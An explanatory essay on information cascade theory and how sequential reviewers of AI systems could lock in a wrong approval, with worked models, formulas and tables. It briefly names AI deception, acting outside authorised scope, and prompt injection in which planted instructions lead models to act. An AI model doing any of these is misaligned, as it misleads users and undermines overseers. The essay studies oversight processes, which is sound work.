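# Information cascades: how a sequence of rational decisions can lock in a wrong judgment, and what this means for reviews of AI misbehavior

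## What an information cascade is and where the idea came from

An information cascade occurs when people make decisions one after another, each seeing what earlier people decided, and those earlier choices outweigh the next person's own evidence. That person then does best to make the same choice whatever their evidence is. Economists developed the idea around 1990 to explain why people in one place so often behave alike, and why what they all do is sometimes a mistake.

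*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced information cascades using its own submission to journals as an example. Suppose a referee rejects the paper, and the referee at the next journal hears about the rejection. Referees make mistakes but do better than chance, so the earlier rejection is a reason to think slightly less of the paper. If the second referee also rejects it, a third who hears of both rejections has more reason to do the same. Eventually a referee may like the paper but reject it because of the earlier rejections.

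### A small calculation

The referee's own reading is *private evidence*, meaning information that one decision maker has and later ones cannot see. The decision to accept or reject is the *verdict*, which later referees do see. The *prior* is the probability a referee gives to the paper being good before considering any reading or verdict. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising that probability, in which the odds that the paper is good are multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the paper is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the paper is bad.

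Suppose half of all submitted papers are good and a referee's reading is right with probability p = 0.7, called the *accuracy* of the evidence. Good papers get a favorable reading 70 percent of the time and bad papers 30 percent, so a favorable reading multiplies the odds that a paper is good by 7/3 and an unfavorable one by 3/7.

The first referee starts from even odds that the paper is good, reads it, dislikes it and rejects it. The second infers from the rejection that the first disliked the paper, and so starts at odds of 3 to 7. A favorable reading would bring the odds back to even, and we assume that a referee at even odds trusts their own reading. But the second referee also dislikes the paper and rejects it. The third therefore starts at 3/7 × 3/7, or 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 percent that the paper is good. If this referee thinks the paper is excellent, the odds rise to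 3 to 7, a probability of 30 percent, so the paper is still more likely bad than good. The third referee rejects it, and would also have rejected it after an unfavorable reading.

This is an information cascade. The third referee would have rejected either way, so a fourth referee who understands this learns nothing from the third rejection and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of later referees, so even ten rejections reflect only the first two referees' readings.

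The 16 percent is the *public belief*, the probability that the paper is good as judged by an outsider who saw only the verdicts. The *approval bar* is the probability at or above which a decision maker approves. It is one half here because the example treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong approval did nine times the harm of a wrong refusal, the bar would be nine tenths. The *log-odds* of a claim are the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Using log-odds turns the multiplication into addition. Each reading in the example then counts for plus or minus 0.85, so two unfavorable readings outweigh a favorable one.

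Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that only a rejection cascade can form in the journal example, because an acceptance ends the process. When people can keep adopting or approving the same thing, cascades of either acceptance or rejection can form.

### Three papers in one year

Three papers presented the idea in 1992. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) wanted to explain a broad class of choices in which people look at what others are doing, such as which shop or school to pick, how many children to have, whether to take up a new technology, and which research topic to work on. His clearest example came from an anonymous referee. A hundred people arrive one by one at two neighboring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is the better one, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and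 99 of them favor B. The one person whose tip favors A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second person infers that tip from the choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could see all the tips would be practically certain that B was better.

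Banerjee noted that if the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of one tip for A and one for B. The third person, who also had a tip for B, would then have chosen B, and so would everyone after. The second person was sensible to ignore her tip, but doing so left later people worse off. Banerjee called this the "herd externality". It is now more often called an *information externality*, the loss to later decision makers when someone acts on their best guess without revealing their own evidence.

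Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, studied a narrower case, the sale of shares in a company's initial public offering. When an issuer sells shares to one investor after another, later investors can see whether earlier ones bought, and they may soon find it best to ignore their own information about the company. Welch's model predicts that offerings succeed or fail quickly, and that an issuer may set the price low to rule out failure.

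The joint article by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch grew partly out of a 1989 draft by Welch. The three wanted to explain both why people conform and why conformity can suddenly collapse. For example, cohabitation outside marriage was scandalous in the 1950s but barely noticed in the 1980s, and campuses full of protest in the 1960s later fell quiet. If people conform to avoid punishment, or because doing what others do is an advantage, a habit should grow firmer as more people share it. A cascade rests on a few early decisions however many people join later, so a modest amount of new information can overturn it.

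Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrated the idea with tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times as high in others, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. This is what one would expect if doctors in each region had copied a few early adopters, but it doesn't prove that they did, because doctors also share teachers and worry about their reputations. Bikhchandani and colleagues conceded that real cases usually mix cascades with other pressures toward agreement. They offered a theory with illustrations, and ended by suggesting that someone test it in experiments.

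Banerjee wrote of "herd behavior", and the joint article of "informational cascades". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey by the same group and the mathematician Omer Tamuz, notes that the two terms had meant essentially the same thing, but that economists had come to use "herding" in several other senses. The survey therefore distinguishes between them. A *herd* is a run of decision makers who all choose the same action from some point on. A *cascade* occurs when a decision maker would have chosen the same action even if their private evidence had pointed in the opposite direction.

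Herds and cascades often occur together, but they don't have to. If twenty referees each read a hopeless paper and reject it because they find it hopeless, they form a herd, but none of them has ignored any evidence. A person can also be in a cascade while privately agreeing with the crowd. The third referee above was already in a cascade before opening the manuscript. Unanimous verdicts alone therefore don't show how much evidence lies behind them.

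### Why the result surprised people

Sociologists and anthropologists had models of how people copy each other well before 1990. According to the 2021 survey, most of these models assumed that people follow a mechanical rule, such as drifting toward the average opinion of those around them. Wrong judgments are unsurprising when people follow such a crude rule.

The people in the 1992 models apply Bayes' rule without error, and they know the order in which everyone decided and how reliable everyone's evidence is. They have no wish to conform for its own sake. Banerjee also stressed that they keep the full return on their own choices, so they have no incentive to impress a boss. Each person is right to join the crowd, because joining gives at least as good a chance of a correct choice as relying on private evidence alone. The group as a whole has more than enough evidence to settle the question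 if someone could collect it. But the group can still choose wrongly, and in the basic model it does so quite often, even when each person's evidence is fairly good.

The survey compares two cases that differ only in what people can see of those who chose before them. If they can see both the earlier choices and the private evidence behind them, evidence accumulates until late arrivals almost surely choose correctly. If only the choices are visible, the public belief stops improving after the first few people. People reason equally well in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the information they inherit.

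These assumptions are demanding. Few people know exactly how reliable their predecessors were or what those predecessors had seen, and the survey describes perfect rationality as unrealistic in complicated social networks. So the models do not describe how people in committees or markets actually reason. But they show that competent, honest people can reach the same conclusion one after another without having good collective grounds for it.

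### How this differs from the normalization of deviance

The *normalization of deviance* is a related idea from research on accidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which reconstructed how engineers and managers at NASA, the American space agency, came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with booster rocket seals they knew were prone to damage. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) explained that the damage was "normalized" in the sense that the people responsible for assessing the boosters first took it as a sign of danger, because the design was not performing as predicted, and then reinterpreted it as acceptable after analysis. The most important decision was the first, when they had expected no damage to the seals, found some, and accepted it. That set a precedent for the next launch, and over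 the years they accepted more and more damage. Each step looked unremarkable to those who took it. Vaughan found that the people involved were following NASA's procedures and culture, not breaking rules, and she described their behavior as conformity.

Vaughan's engineers, like the referees, were not careless. In her account, the group's boundary of acceptable risk shifted as its own evidence accumulated, and it came to read as normal what it had once read as a warning. In a cascade, nobody's standard has to change. Every referee in the example held the paper to the same bar of one half, and the paper failed because favorable readings never reached later referees. A remedy for one problem may therefore do little for the other. Restoring the original standard would not help the referees, who never abandoned it, and passing on all the data would not have been enough at NASA, where the assessors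 already had the flight results. An organization can suffer from both problems at once.

Willison (2025), a software developer, endorsed on his weblog an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's term to AI. Rehberger discusses companies that let language models take consequential actions based on text from untrusted sources, which can contain instructions planted by an attacker. He argues that because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies become less careful or drop human oversight. His argument is based on observation, without measurements, and concerns slipping standards. In a cascade, reviewers could keep approving bad behavior without lowering their standards.

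### The model in terms of AI review

When the model is applied to reviews of AI misbehavior, the unknown state is whether it is acceptable to release a system with some observed kind of misbehavior, such as deceiving users or acting outside its authorized scope. Reviewers consider the question in turn, perhaps starting with the developer's safety team, followed by a board above it, an outside body, and later another company with a similar system. Each reviewer's private evidence is the results of their own tests, and their verdict is to approve or refuse. The approval bar is the minimum probability of acceptability at which a reviewer will approve. The public belief is the probability of acceptability that someone would assign if they knew only the sequence of approvals and refusals.

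With the numbers from the journal example, two approvals from reviewers whose tests are right seven times in ten would be enough to start a cascade. A third reviewer whose own tests suggested that the deception was serious would still put the probability that it was acceptable at 70 percent, and would approve it if the bar were one half. Later reviewers could not tell from that verdict what the third reviewer's tests had shown.

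How closely real reviews resemble this depends on what reviewers pass on to each other. A *system card* is a document a developer publishes about a model's test results and the risks it found. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which capabilities or behaviors call for which safeguards, or for holding back a release. An *external evaluator* is an organization outside the developer that tests a model and reports the results. A later reviewer who reads detailed test results in a system card has evidence to work from and is not in the position of the third referee, but a card that records only that reviewers considered a behavior and judged it acceptable gives the later reviewer just their verdict.

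Applying the theory to AI reviews is an inference from economics. The 1992 papers deal with fashions, restaurants and share offerings, and none of them tests the theory on a safety review. The basic model also fits AI reviews imperfectly, because it assumes that the right answer is the same for everyone, so all disagreement comes from differing evidence. Reviewers of AI systems may agree on every test result and still disagree about how much deception is tolerable, in which case one reviewer's approval gives another less information about the facts. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to start later and less often when people's interests differ in this way. But they added that someone who does not know how an earlier decision maker's interests differ from their own may follow that person into a choice that suits only the predecessor.

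## How quickly private evidence stops counting: the basic model

The journal example covered only a few referees and one level of accuracy, 0.7. Its model can be solved completely, so we can calculate how soon a cascade starts, how often it is wrong, and how much better the same people would do if they could see each other's evidence. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues did this for people deciding whether to adopt some behavior. Here the people are reviewers who decide in turn whether to approve an AI system with a known kind of misbehavior. The percentages describe the model and are not measurements of real reviews.

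The misbehavior is either acceptable or unacceptable, and at the start the two are equally likely. Each reviewer runs tests that come out favorable or unfavorable. All reviewers' tests have the same accuracy p, and their errors are independent. Reviewers know p and see all earlier verdicts in order, but not the test results behind them. The approval bar is again a probability of one half that the misbehavior is acceptable. A reviewer whose estimate is exactly one half flips a fair coin, whereas the referees in the journal example trusted their own reading, and this difference matters a good deal.

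### The first three reviewers

The first reviewer has only their own tests to go on. If the result is favorable, the probability that the misbehavior is acceptable is p and the reviewer approves; if it is unfavorable, the probability is 1 − p and the reviewer refuses. Anyone who sees the verdict can therefore infer the result, and can count an approval as one favorable result.

Suppose the first reviewer approved. If the second reviewer also gets a favorable result, they approve too. If the second gets an unfavorable result, it cancels the first reviewer's favorable one, the odds are even, and the second flips a coin. A refusal from the second reviewer can therefore only mean an unfavorable result, but an approval can come from a favorable result or from an unfavorable one followed by a coin flip.

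The second reviewer's approval is ambiguous, so it is weaker evidence than a favorable test result that everyone could see. If the misbehavior is acceptable, the second reviewer approves with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is (1 + p)/2. If it is unacceptable, the probability is (1 − p) + p/2, or (2 − p)/2. The second approval therefore multiplies the odds that the misbehavior is acceptable by (1 + p)/(2 − p). With p = 0.7 this is 1.7/1.3, or about 1.31, whereas a visible favorable result would multiply the odds by 7/3, or about 2.33. In log-odds, the second approval adds 0.27, a little under a third of the 0.85 that the visible result would add.

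Now suppose that both reviewers approved and the third gets an unfavorable result. That result exactly cancels the first approval, leaving only the weak evidence of the second. The odds that the misbehavior is acceptable are then (1 + p) to (2 − p), a probability of (1 + p)/3. This is above one half whenever p is above one half, so the third reviewer approves despite the unfavorable result. With p = 0.7 the probability is 57 percent. The third reviewer would also approve after a favorable result, so the verdict no longer depends on the private evidence and the third reviewer is in a cascade. By the same argument, two refusals start a cascade of refusal.

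If the first two reviewers disagreed, the second must have had the opposite result from the first. The two results cancel, so the third reviewer starts from even odds, as the first did.

### Only the lead matters

The same reasoning applies to each later reviewer. The *lead* is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals. When it is zero, the next reviewer follows their own evidence. When it is one in either direction, the next reviewer gives the leading verdict if their evidence agrees with it and flips a coin if it doesn't. When it reaches two in either direction, a cascade starts. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture slides on the 1992 article, compares this to deuce in tennis, where the game continues until one player is two points ahead.

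A reviewer therefore needs to know only the tally. If the first four verdicts are approve, refuse, refuse, approve, the fifth reviewer is in the same position as the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that a published count of adoptions and rejections would serve as well as a full record of who did what.

Once a cascade has started, the tally includes copied verdicts. In *Social Learning of Ranking*, Haddadan and Gao (2026) described how a rational newcomer handles this. Their paper studies people who rank many items by comparing two at a time, and for any one pair it reduces to the model here, with ties going to a person's own evidence. A newcomer who sees a lead of five knows that the later verdicts in the run were copies and ignores them. The remaining lead of two still outweighs the newcomer's own evidence.

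The required lead does not depend on p. If the tests are poor, each earlier verdict is weak evidence, but so is the reviewer's own result, so the comparison comes out the same way. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) proves the corresponding result for people who trust their own evidence at a tie. With an even prior, a cascade begins at the third person if and only if the first two agreed. If the prior or the approval bar favors release, the required lead changes and is different for approval and refusal.

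### How soon a cascade starts and how often it is wrong

The probabilities are easiest to find by taking reviewers in pairs. A pair that starts from a lead of zero either starts a cascade or returns the lead to zero. It returns to zero only if the two test results differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the coin then falls against the first reviewer's verdict, which has probability one half. The chance that a pair settles nothing is the product of these, p(1 − p) or p − p². For an even number n of reviewers there are n/2 pairs, so

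probability of no cascade after n reviewers = (p − p²)^(n/2).

With p = 0.7, the chance that no cascade has started is 21 percent after two reviewers, 4.4 percent after four and 0.9 percent after six. On average, about two and a half reviewers decide before a cascade starts. Less accurate tests delay it only slightly. When p is barely above one half, each pair of reviewers has about a three in four chance of starting a cascade if none has started yet, and the chance that ten reviewers decide without starting one is below 0.1 percent.

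For the chance that the cascade is correct, suppose the misbehavior is in fact acceptable. Both members of a pair approve with probability p × (1 + p)/2. Both refuse with probability (1 − p) × (2 − p)/2. These add up to 1 − p + p², the chance that the pair settles the matter. A pair that settles nothing leaves the next pair with the same chances, so the probability that the eventual cascade is correct is the first figure divided by the sum:

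probability of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

probability of a wrong cascade = (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The formulas are the same if the misbehavior is unacceptable, since the model treats the two states alike. They give the outcome after a long sequence of reviewers. For exactly n reviewers, both are multiplied by 1 − (p − p²)^(n/2), the chance that a cascade has started by then.

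| Accuracy (p) | One reviewer alone is wrong | Wrong cascade, coin flip at a tie | Wrong cascade, own evidence at a tie | Majority of nine independent reviewers is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 24.7% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The fourth column gives the chance of a correct cascade as p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This formula comes from a version of the 2021 survey in which Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people at even odds follow their own evidence. The nine independent reviewers in the last column test and vote without seeing anyone else's verdict.

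With better evidence, cascades start sooner and are more often right. But with the coin flip, seeing all the earlier verdicts helps only a little, reducing the chance of error from 30 percent to 24.7 percent at p = 0.7. If reviewers could see all the earlier test results, late reviewers would almost never be wrong, so seeing only the verdicts gives less than a fifth of the possible improvement. In the version of their survey that uses the coin flip, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that this share is always below one half and falls toward zero as the evidence gets noisier. With p = 0.51, a reviewer at the end of a very long line is right 51.3 percent of the time.

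The chance of a wrong cascade depends heavily on the tie rule, as the third and fourth columns show, but neither rule brings it to zero at any accuracy below one. Exact ties also arise partly because the model assumes that every test is equally reliable.

### The case p = 0.7 in full

Suppose the misbehavior of a thousand AI systems is in fact unacceptable, and each system has its own sequence of reviewers with p = 0.7. The first reviewers approve 300 systems because they get misleadingly favorable results, and refuse the other 700.

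The second reviewers get favorable results for 90 of the 300 approved systems and approve them. They get unfavorable results for the other 210 and flip coins, approving 105 and refusing 105. Among the 700 refused systems, they get unfavorable results for 490 and refuse them. They flip coins for the remaining 210, approving 105 and refusing 105.

After two reviewers, 195 systems have two approvals, and every later reviewer will approve them. Another 595 have two refusals, and 210 have a split verdict. The next two reviewers both approve about 41 of these, both refuse about 125, and split on the other 44. Eventually, about 247 of the thousand systems end up in a cascade of approval and 753 in a cascade of refusal.

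Of the first 195 wrong approvals, only 90 followed two misleading test results. In the other 105 cases, the second reviewer's tests correctly showed a problem, but the reviewer approved the system on a coin flip, so later reviewers couldn't learn what the tests had shown. More than half of the wrong cascades therefore began with evenly split evidence. If the second reviewers had trusted their own tests whenever the odds were even, 90 systems would have received two approvals, 490 would have received two refusals, and 420 would have gone on to the next pair. In the end, about 155 systems would have been wrongly approved.

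The public belief, which is what an outsider should believe after seeing only the verdicts, rises from 50 to 70 percent with the first approval. The second approval multiplies the odds by 1.31 and brings the belief to about 75 percent. A third adds nothing, because the third reviewer would have approved whatever the tests showed. The public belief therefore stays at about 75 percent whether three reviewers have approved or three thousand, and about one in four such unanimous approvals is a mistake. Wolitzky (2022) told students in *Lecture 23* of a networks course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that rational people don't become more and more convinced as a herd continues.

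Reviewers who give the same verdict can still hold quite different private beliefs. After two approvals, a reviewer with favorable tests and one with unfavorable tests both approve, but the first puts the chance that the misbehavior is acceptable at 88 percent and the second puts it at 57 percent.

The ceiling on public belief also holds without the coin flip. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the general version the Two-Signal Principle: public belief cannot settle at a level that would take more than two pieces of the strongest available evidence to justify. Once earlier verdicts are worth more than one such piece, the next reviewer's own result cannot overturn them, so that reviewer's verdict adds no evidence. Public belief could pass the two-piece limit only if a later verdict added evidence, and none does. With p = 0.7 and reviewers who trust their own tests at a tie, the ceiling is 84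 percent.

Nine reviewers who worked independently and took a majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. Three would be right 78 percent of the time, which is still better than the 75 percent reached by any number of reviewers who decide in sequence and flip a coin at ties. The independent panel does better because its vote counts every member's results, even though each reviewer in the sequence runs the same tests and is at least as likely to be right as a panel member voting alone.

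### The same evidence in a different order

Suppose two of four reviewers will get favorable results and the other two unfavorable ones. If the favorable results come first, the first two reviewers approve, and the third and fourth follow them despite their own tests, as does everyone after them. If the unfavorable results come first, everyone refuses. In both cases the four results together are evenly balanced and give no evidence about whether the misbehavior is acceptable.

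The first result keeps its advantage even when favorable and unfavorable results alternate. If the order is favorable, unfavorable, favorable, unfavorable, the first reviewer approves and the second flips a coin. Half the time the second reviewer approves too, which starts a cascade. Otherwise the third reviewer approves on their own evidence and the fourth flips a coin. The chance that an approval cascade starts within the four reviews is therefore three in four, and a refusal cascade cannot start. If the sequence begins with an unfavorable result instead, the chances of approval and refusal cascades are reversed.

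Two misleading early results can outweigh any amount of later evidence. If the first two results are favorable and the next 98 are unfavorable, all hundred reviewers approve. A split that extreme is very unlikely when p is 0.7, but in a wrong cascade of approval, about 70 percent of the reviewers who join have test results that correctly show the misbehavior to be unacceptable.

The outcome is therefore hard to predict even for someone who knows the truth. If two separate sequences of reviewers judged the same system at p = 0.7, they would end in opposite cascades about 37 percent of the time. Anyone who saw only one sequence would find its verdicts unanimous, except perhaps for a few split ones at the start.

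### Visible verdicts and visible evidence

The comparison between visible choices and visible evidence goes back to the 1992 article by Bikhchandani and colleagues. They pointed out that, given the same evidence in the same order, the two arrangements produce the same verdicts until a cascade starts. After that, the verdicts can differ. When evidence is visible, a reviewer who sees two earlier favorable results will still approve after a single unfavorable one, because two outweigh one. But the unfavorable result goes on the record, so the next reviewer counts it, and if enough unfavorable results follow, reviewers start refusing.

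When every result is visible, the best verdict is the one that most results favor, and Haddadan and Gao noted that its chance of being wrong falls exponentially as results accumulate. In log-odds, with p = 0.7, each new result adds 0.85 in the right direction 70 percent of the time and 0.85 in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time, an average gain of about 0.34. After thirty reviewers, the expected total is about 10 in favor of the truth, or odds of more than 20,000 to 1. When only verdicts are visible, the total stops at about 1.1 and may favor the wrong verdict.

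This convergence depends on reviewers making independent errors. Publishing all the results keeps information from being lost, but it would not correct a flaw in a test that every reviewer used.

Bikhchandani and colleagues chose to study the case where only verdicts are visible because it is the least informative one. They also thought it realistic in one respect, since people may trust what others do more than what they say.

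### Who bears the loss

At p = 0.7, a third reviewer who follows two matching verdicts is right 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one who relies on their own tests. Every later reviewer faces the same comparison.

To measure how much following earlier verdicts reduces later reviewers' accuracy, suppose the first two reviewers approved and the third decided by their own tests alone, and everyone knew this. About 60 percent of the time, the third reviewer's tests are favorable and they approve. The public belief then rises to 88 percent, and the fourth reviewer does best to approve too. The other 40 percent of the time, the third reviewer refuses. The public belief then falls to 57 percent, low enough that the fourth reviewer does best to follow their own tests, which are right 70 percent of the time. Overall, the fourth reviewer is right 80.6 percent of the time.

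By revealing their evidence, the third reviewer lowers their own accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and raises the fourth reviewer's by the same amount. Every later reviewer can do at least as well as the fourth by copying the fourth's verdict, so if a thousand reviewers were still to come, each would gain at least five points. The third reviewer gets none of that gain. Because of this information externality, someone who cares only about the accuracy of their own verdict has no reason to make the sacrifice. Reviewers who cared about the whole sequence would have a reason to reveal their evidence even if it made their own verdicts less accurate.

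The second reviewer's coin flip is an even clearer case, because a reviewer at even odds is just as likely to be right by following their own tests as by flipping a coin. Yet at p = 0.7, having reviewers follow their own tests at a tie raises the long-run chance of a correct cascade from 75 to 84 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a second decision maker who slightly overrates their own evidence while everyone else knows its true accuracy. That person never flips a coin, so the first two choices reveal both pieces of evidence, and on average everyone from the third person on makes better decisions.

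## The conditions a cascade needs: coarse verdicts, limited evidence, costly checking

The basic model assumes that reviewers can only approve or refuse, that no test result is ever very strong, and that testing takes no time or effort. In this model, cascades depend on the first two assumptions. If reviewers can grade their verdicts finely, or if some of them may find arbitrarily strong evidence, a wrong consensus need not last. The third assumption makes cascades less likely. When testing takes time or effort, cascades can form even where graded verdicts or strong evidence would otherwise have prevented them.

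### Coarse verdicts

Suppose each reviewer publishes a number between 0 and 1 instead of approving or refusing. The reviewer's penalty is the squared distance between that number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the misbehavior is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Reviewers then minimize their expected penalty by publishing their honest estimate of the probability that the misbehavior is acceptable. With p = 0.7, a first reviewer with a favorable result publishes 0.70. The second publishes 0.84 after another favorable result and 0.50 after an unfavorable one, so anyone can work out what the second reviewer's tests showed. The same goes for every later reviewer. Because no evidence is lost, no cascade forms and the public belief converges on the truth.

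The economist I. H. Lee studied this case in 1993. Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, showed that a continuous scale doesn't always prevent cascades. Ali calls a decision *responsive* if any change in a person's belief, however small, changes their best choice. Reporting a probability under the squared penalty is responsive, but not if the form rejects numbers below 0.25. A reviewer whose estimate is 0.20 and one whose estimate is 0.02 then both write 0.25. At p = 0.7, once there have been three more unfavorable results than favorable ones, even a reviewer with a favorable result has an estimate of only about 0.16. Everyone from then on writes 0.25 whatever their tests show, although the scale still has infinitely many values.

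How often such exceptions arise in practice is debatable. Ali cites a proof by Itai Arieli and Manuel Mueller-Frank that nearly all continuous payoff functions give responsive decisions, provided the scale has no isolated points. But a second paper, Ali's *Herding with costly information* (2018), includes ordinary exceptions. For example, an investor can put any amount into a risky asset, but the best amount is zero if the chance that it pays off is low enough. A cautious investor and a very pessimistic one then both invest nothing.

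Banerjee's formal model is also an exception. The best option is an unknown point between 0 and 1, and people earn something only if they choose exactly that point. Some people have no tip, and the others have one that is either exactly right or worthless, but they can't tell which. Suppose an earlier person chose 0.62. That choice might be exactly right, but 0.63 almost certainly isn't, so someone who doubts 0.62 gains nothing by moving slightly away from it. They either copy the earlier choice or abandon it, so a small difference in their evidence usually doesn't change what they choose.

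Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens between the two extremes, when reviewers choose from M evenly spaced numbers that always include 0 and 1. They kept the squared penalty and assumed that a reviewer who finds two options equally good follows their own evidence. They measured error as the root mean squared distance between the truth and the verdict reviewers eventually settle on, which would be 0 if that verdict were always right and 1 if it were always the opposite of the truth. With p = 0.7, the error is 0.5 with three options and less than 0.2 with five.

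Having three options is worse than having two. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, a first reviewer whose estimate is 0.70 publishes 1, which reveals the favorable result. The expected penalty is 0.30, because there is a 30 percent chance of being wrong by 1. If 0.5 is also available, its penalty is certain to be 0.25, so the first reviewer publishes 0.5 whether the result is favorable or unfavorable. The second reviewer therefore learns nothing from the verdict and is in the same position as the first, so every later reviewer publishes 0.5 too. With two options the error would have been about 0.39.

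With five options, a reviewer rounds an estimate of 0.70 to 0.75 and an estimate of 0.30 to 0.25, so the first verdict is informative again. A cascade now starts only when one side leads by four results, rather than two as with two options, and it is wrong about 3 percent of the time.

Noisier evidence requires a much finer scale to reveal the first reviewer's result. With p = 0.51, the first reviewer's estimate is either 0.51 or 0.49. On a scale with 49 options, neighboring options are about 0.021 apart, so 0.5 is the closest option to both estimates. Everyone chooses it, and the 49 options do no better than three. A scale with a middle option hides the first reviewer's result unless it has at least 1/(2p − 1) steps, which is 2.5 steps at p = 0.7 and 50 at p = 0.51.

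Coarse choices don't always cause a cascade. In Ali's model of a financial market, traders can only buy, sell or do nothing, but the dealer's price moves with the public belief. A trader with slightly good news finds the asset slightly too cheap and buys it, however confident the market already is, so trades keep revealing evidence. In the review model, the approval bar stays fixed while the public belief moves away from it.

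Decisions about releasing AI systems seem to meet the condition of coarse verdicts, because a reviewer can choose only release, no release, or one of a few options in between, such as limited access or extra monitoring. If the three-option result carries over, an intermediate verdict such as "acceptable with monitoring" could hide evidence, because reviewers with mildly good and mildly bad results might both choose it. This inference comes from models that do not deal with AI, and it assumes that later reviewers see only the verdict.

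### Limited evidence

On the log-odds scale, the reviewer's calculation is a sum:

reviewer's log-odds = log-odds of the public belief + weight of the reviewer's own evidence.

With an approval bar of one half, the reviewer approves if the sum is above zero. In the basic model at p = 0.7, the reviewer's own evidence always has a weight of plus or minus 0.85, but real test results vary in strength. Evidence is *bounded* if its weight has a ceiling. Once the public log-odds are above that ceiling, no result can bring the sum below zero, and a cascade begins. Evidence is *unbounded* if there is always some chance of a result strong enough to overturn the public belief, however extreme that belief is.

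Smith and Sørensen (2000) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that when everyone wants the same thing, the group is certain to reach the truth in the long run if and only if private evidence is unbounded. To see why unbounded evidence is enough, suppose the public belief settles at 90 percent. Some fixed share of reviewers would still find evidence strong enough to make them refuse, and that share would be larger if the misbehavior were unacceptable. Outsiders could therefore learn the truth from how often reviewers refused, which would move the public belief away from 90 percent. The belief can settle only at certainty, and rational people do not become certain of something false.

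Two tests show the difference between bounded and unbounded evidence. Both give a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score is stronger evidence that the misbehavior is acceptable. Bikhchandani and colleagues take the first test from Smith and Sørensen. In it, every score is equally likely if the misbehavior is unacceptable, and a score of s multiplies the odds of acceptability by ½ + s. The best score multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and the worst halves them, so the evidence is bounded. In the second test, a score of s multiplies the odds by s/(1 − s). A score of 0.99 multiplies them by 99 and a score of 0.999 by 999, so the evidence is unbounded.

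### Cascades that never quite start

With the first test, a reviewer at even odds approves if their score is above 0.5. After one approval, the public odds are 1.25 to 1, and the second reviewer approves if their score is above 0.3. The table shows the case where every reviewer approves.

| Approvals so far | Public belief | Next reviewer refuses, if misbehavior is unacceptable | Next reviewer refuses, if misbehavior is acceptable |
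|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 30% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 19.6% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 63.8% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 66.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

A true cascade would start when the public odds that the misbehavior is acceptable reached 2 to 1, a belief of two thirds, because even the worst score would then only bring a reviewer back to even odds. But each approval closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the odds never reach that point. Though every reviewer could still refuse if their score were bad enough, the chance of a refusal shrinks so fast that refusals eventually stop. If the misbehavior is unacceptable, there is a one in four chance that reviewers end up approving it forever.

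This is a *limit cascade*. Verdicts settle on one choice, possibly the wrong one, even though each reviewer's own evidence could still have changed their verdict. In a 1996 working paper with the same title as their later article, Smith and Sørensen made the general point that herds must form even where cascades never do. A limit cascade is as fragile as a true one. After ten approvals, a single refusal would bring the public belief from 66 percent back to just under 50, because only a reviewer with a very bad score would have refused.

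Whether bounded evidence produces a true cascade or a limit cascade depends on the details of how scores are distributed. Herrera and Hörner proposed a condition they believed separated the two cases for continuous scores, under some technical assumptions. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) gives a counterexample where the condition predicts a cascade but none occurs.

Both are extreme cases of a *partial cascade*, an idea Lee introduced in 1998, in which a person makes the same choice for several different pieces of evidence. By this definition, any reviewer who turns a detailed score into a yes or no is in a partial cascade. In the table, for example, a reviewer who follows five approvals will approve with any score above 0.07, so later reviewers can infer little from that approval about whether the score was excellent or poor.

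### Slow learning

With the second test, which can give evidence of any strength, the reviewers will eventually settle on the right verdict, but they may take a very long time. Suppose the misbehavior is unacceptable. One reviewer working alone would wrongly approve it a quarter of the time. The chance that the first n reviewers all approve it is about 1/(πn), which is 3 percent for ten reviewers and 0.3 percent for a hundred. This chance falls so slowly that the average wait for the first refusal is infinite.

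After ten approvals, the public belief that the misbehavior is acceptable is about 95 percent. If it is in fact unacceptable, there is still a 9 percent chance that the next reviewer will see a score bad enough to refuse. With unbounded evidence, reviewers can therefore become highly confident in a mistake, but a later reviewer can still correct it.

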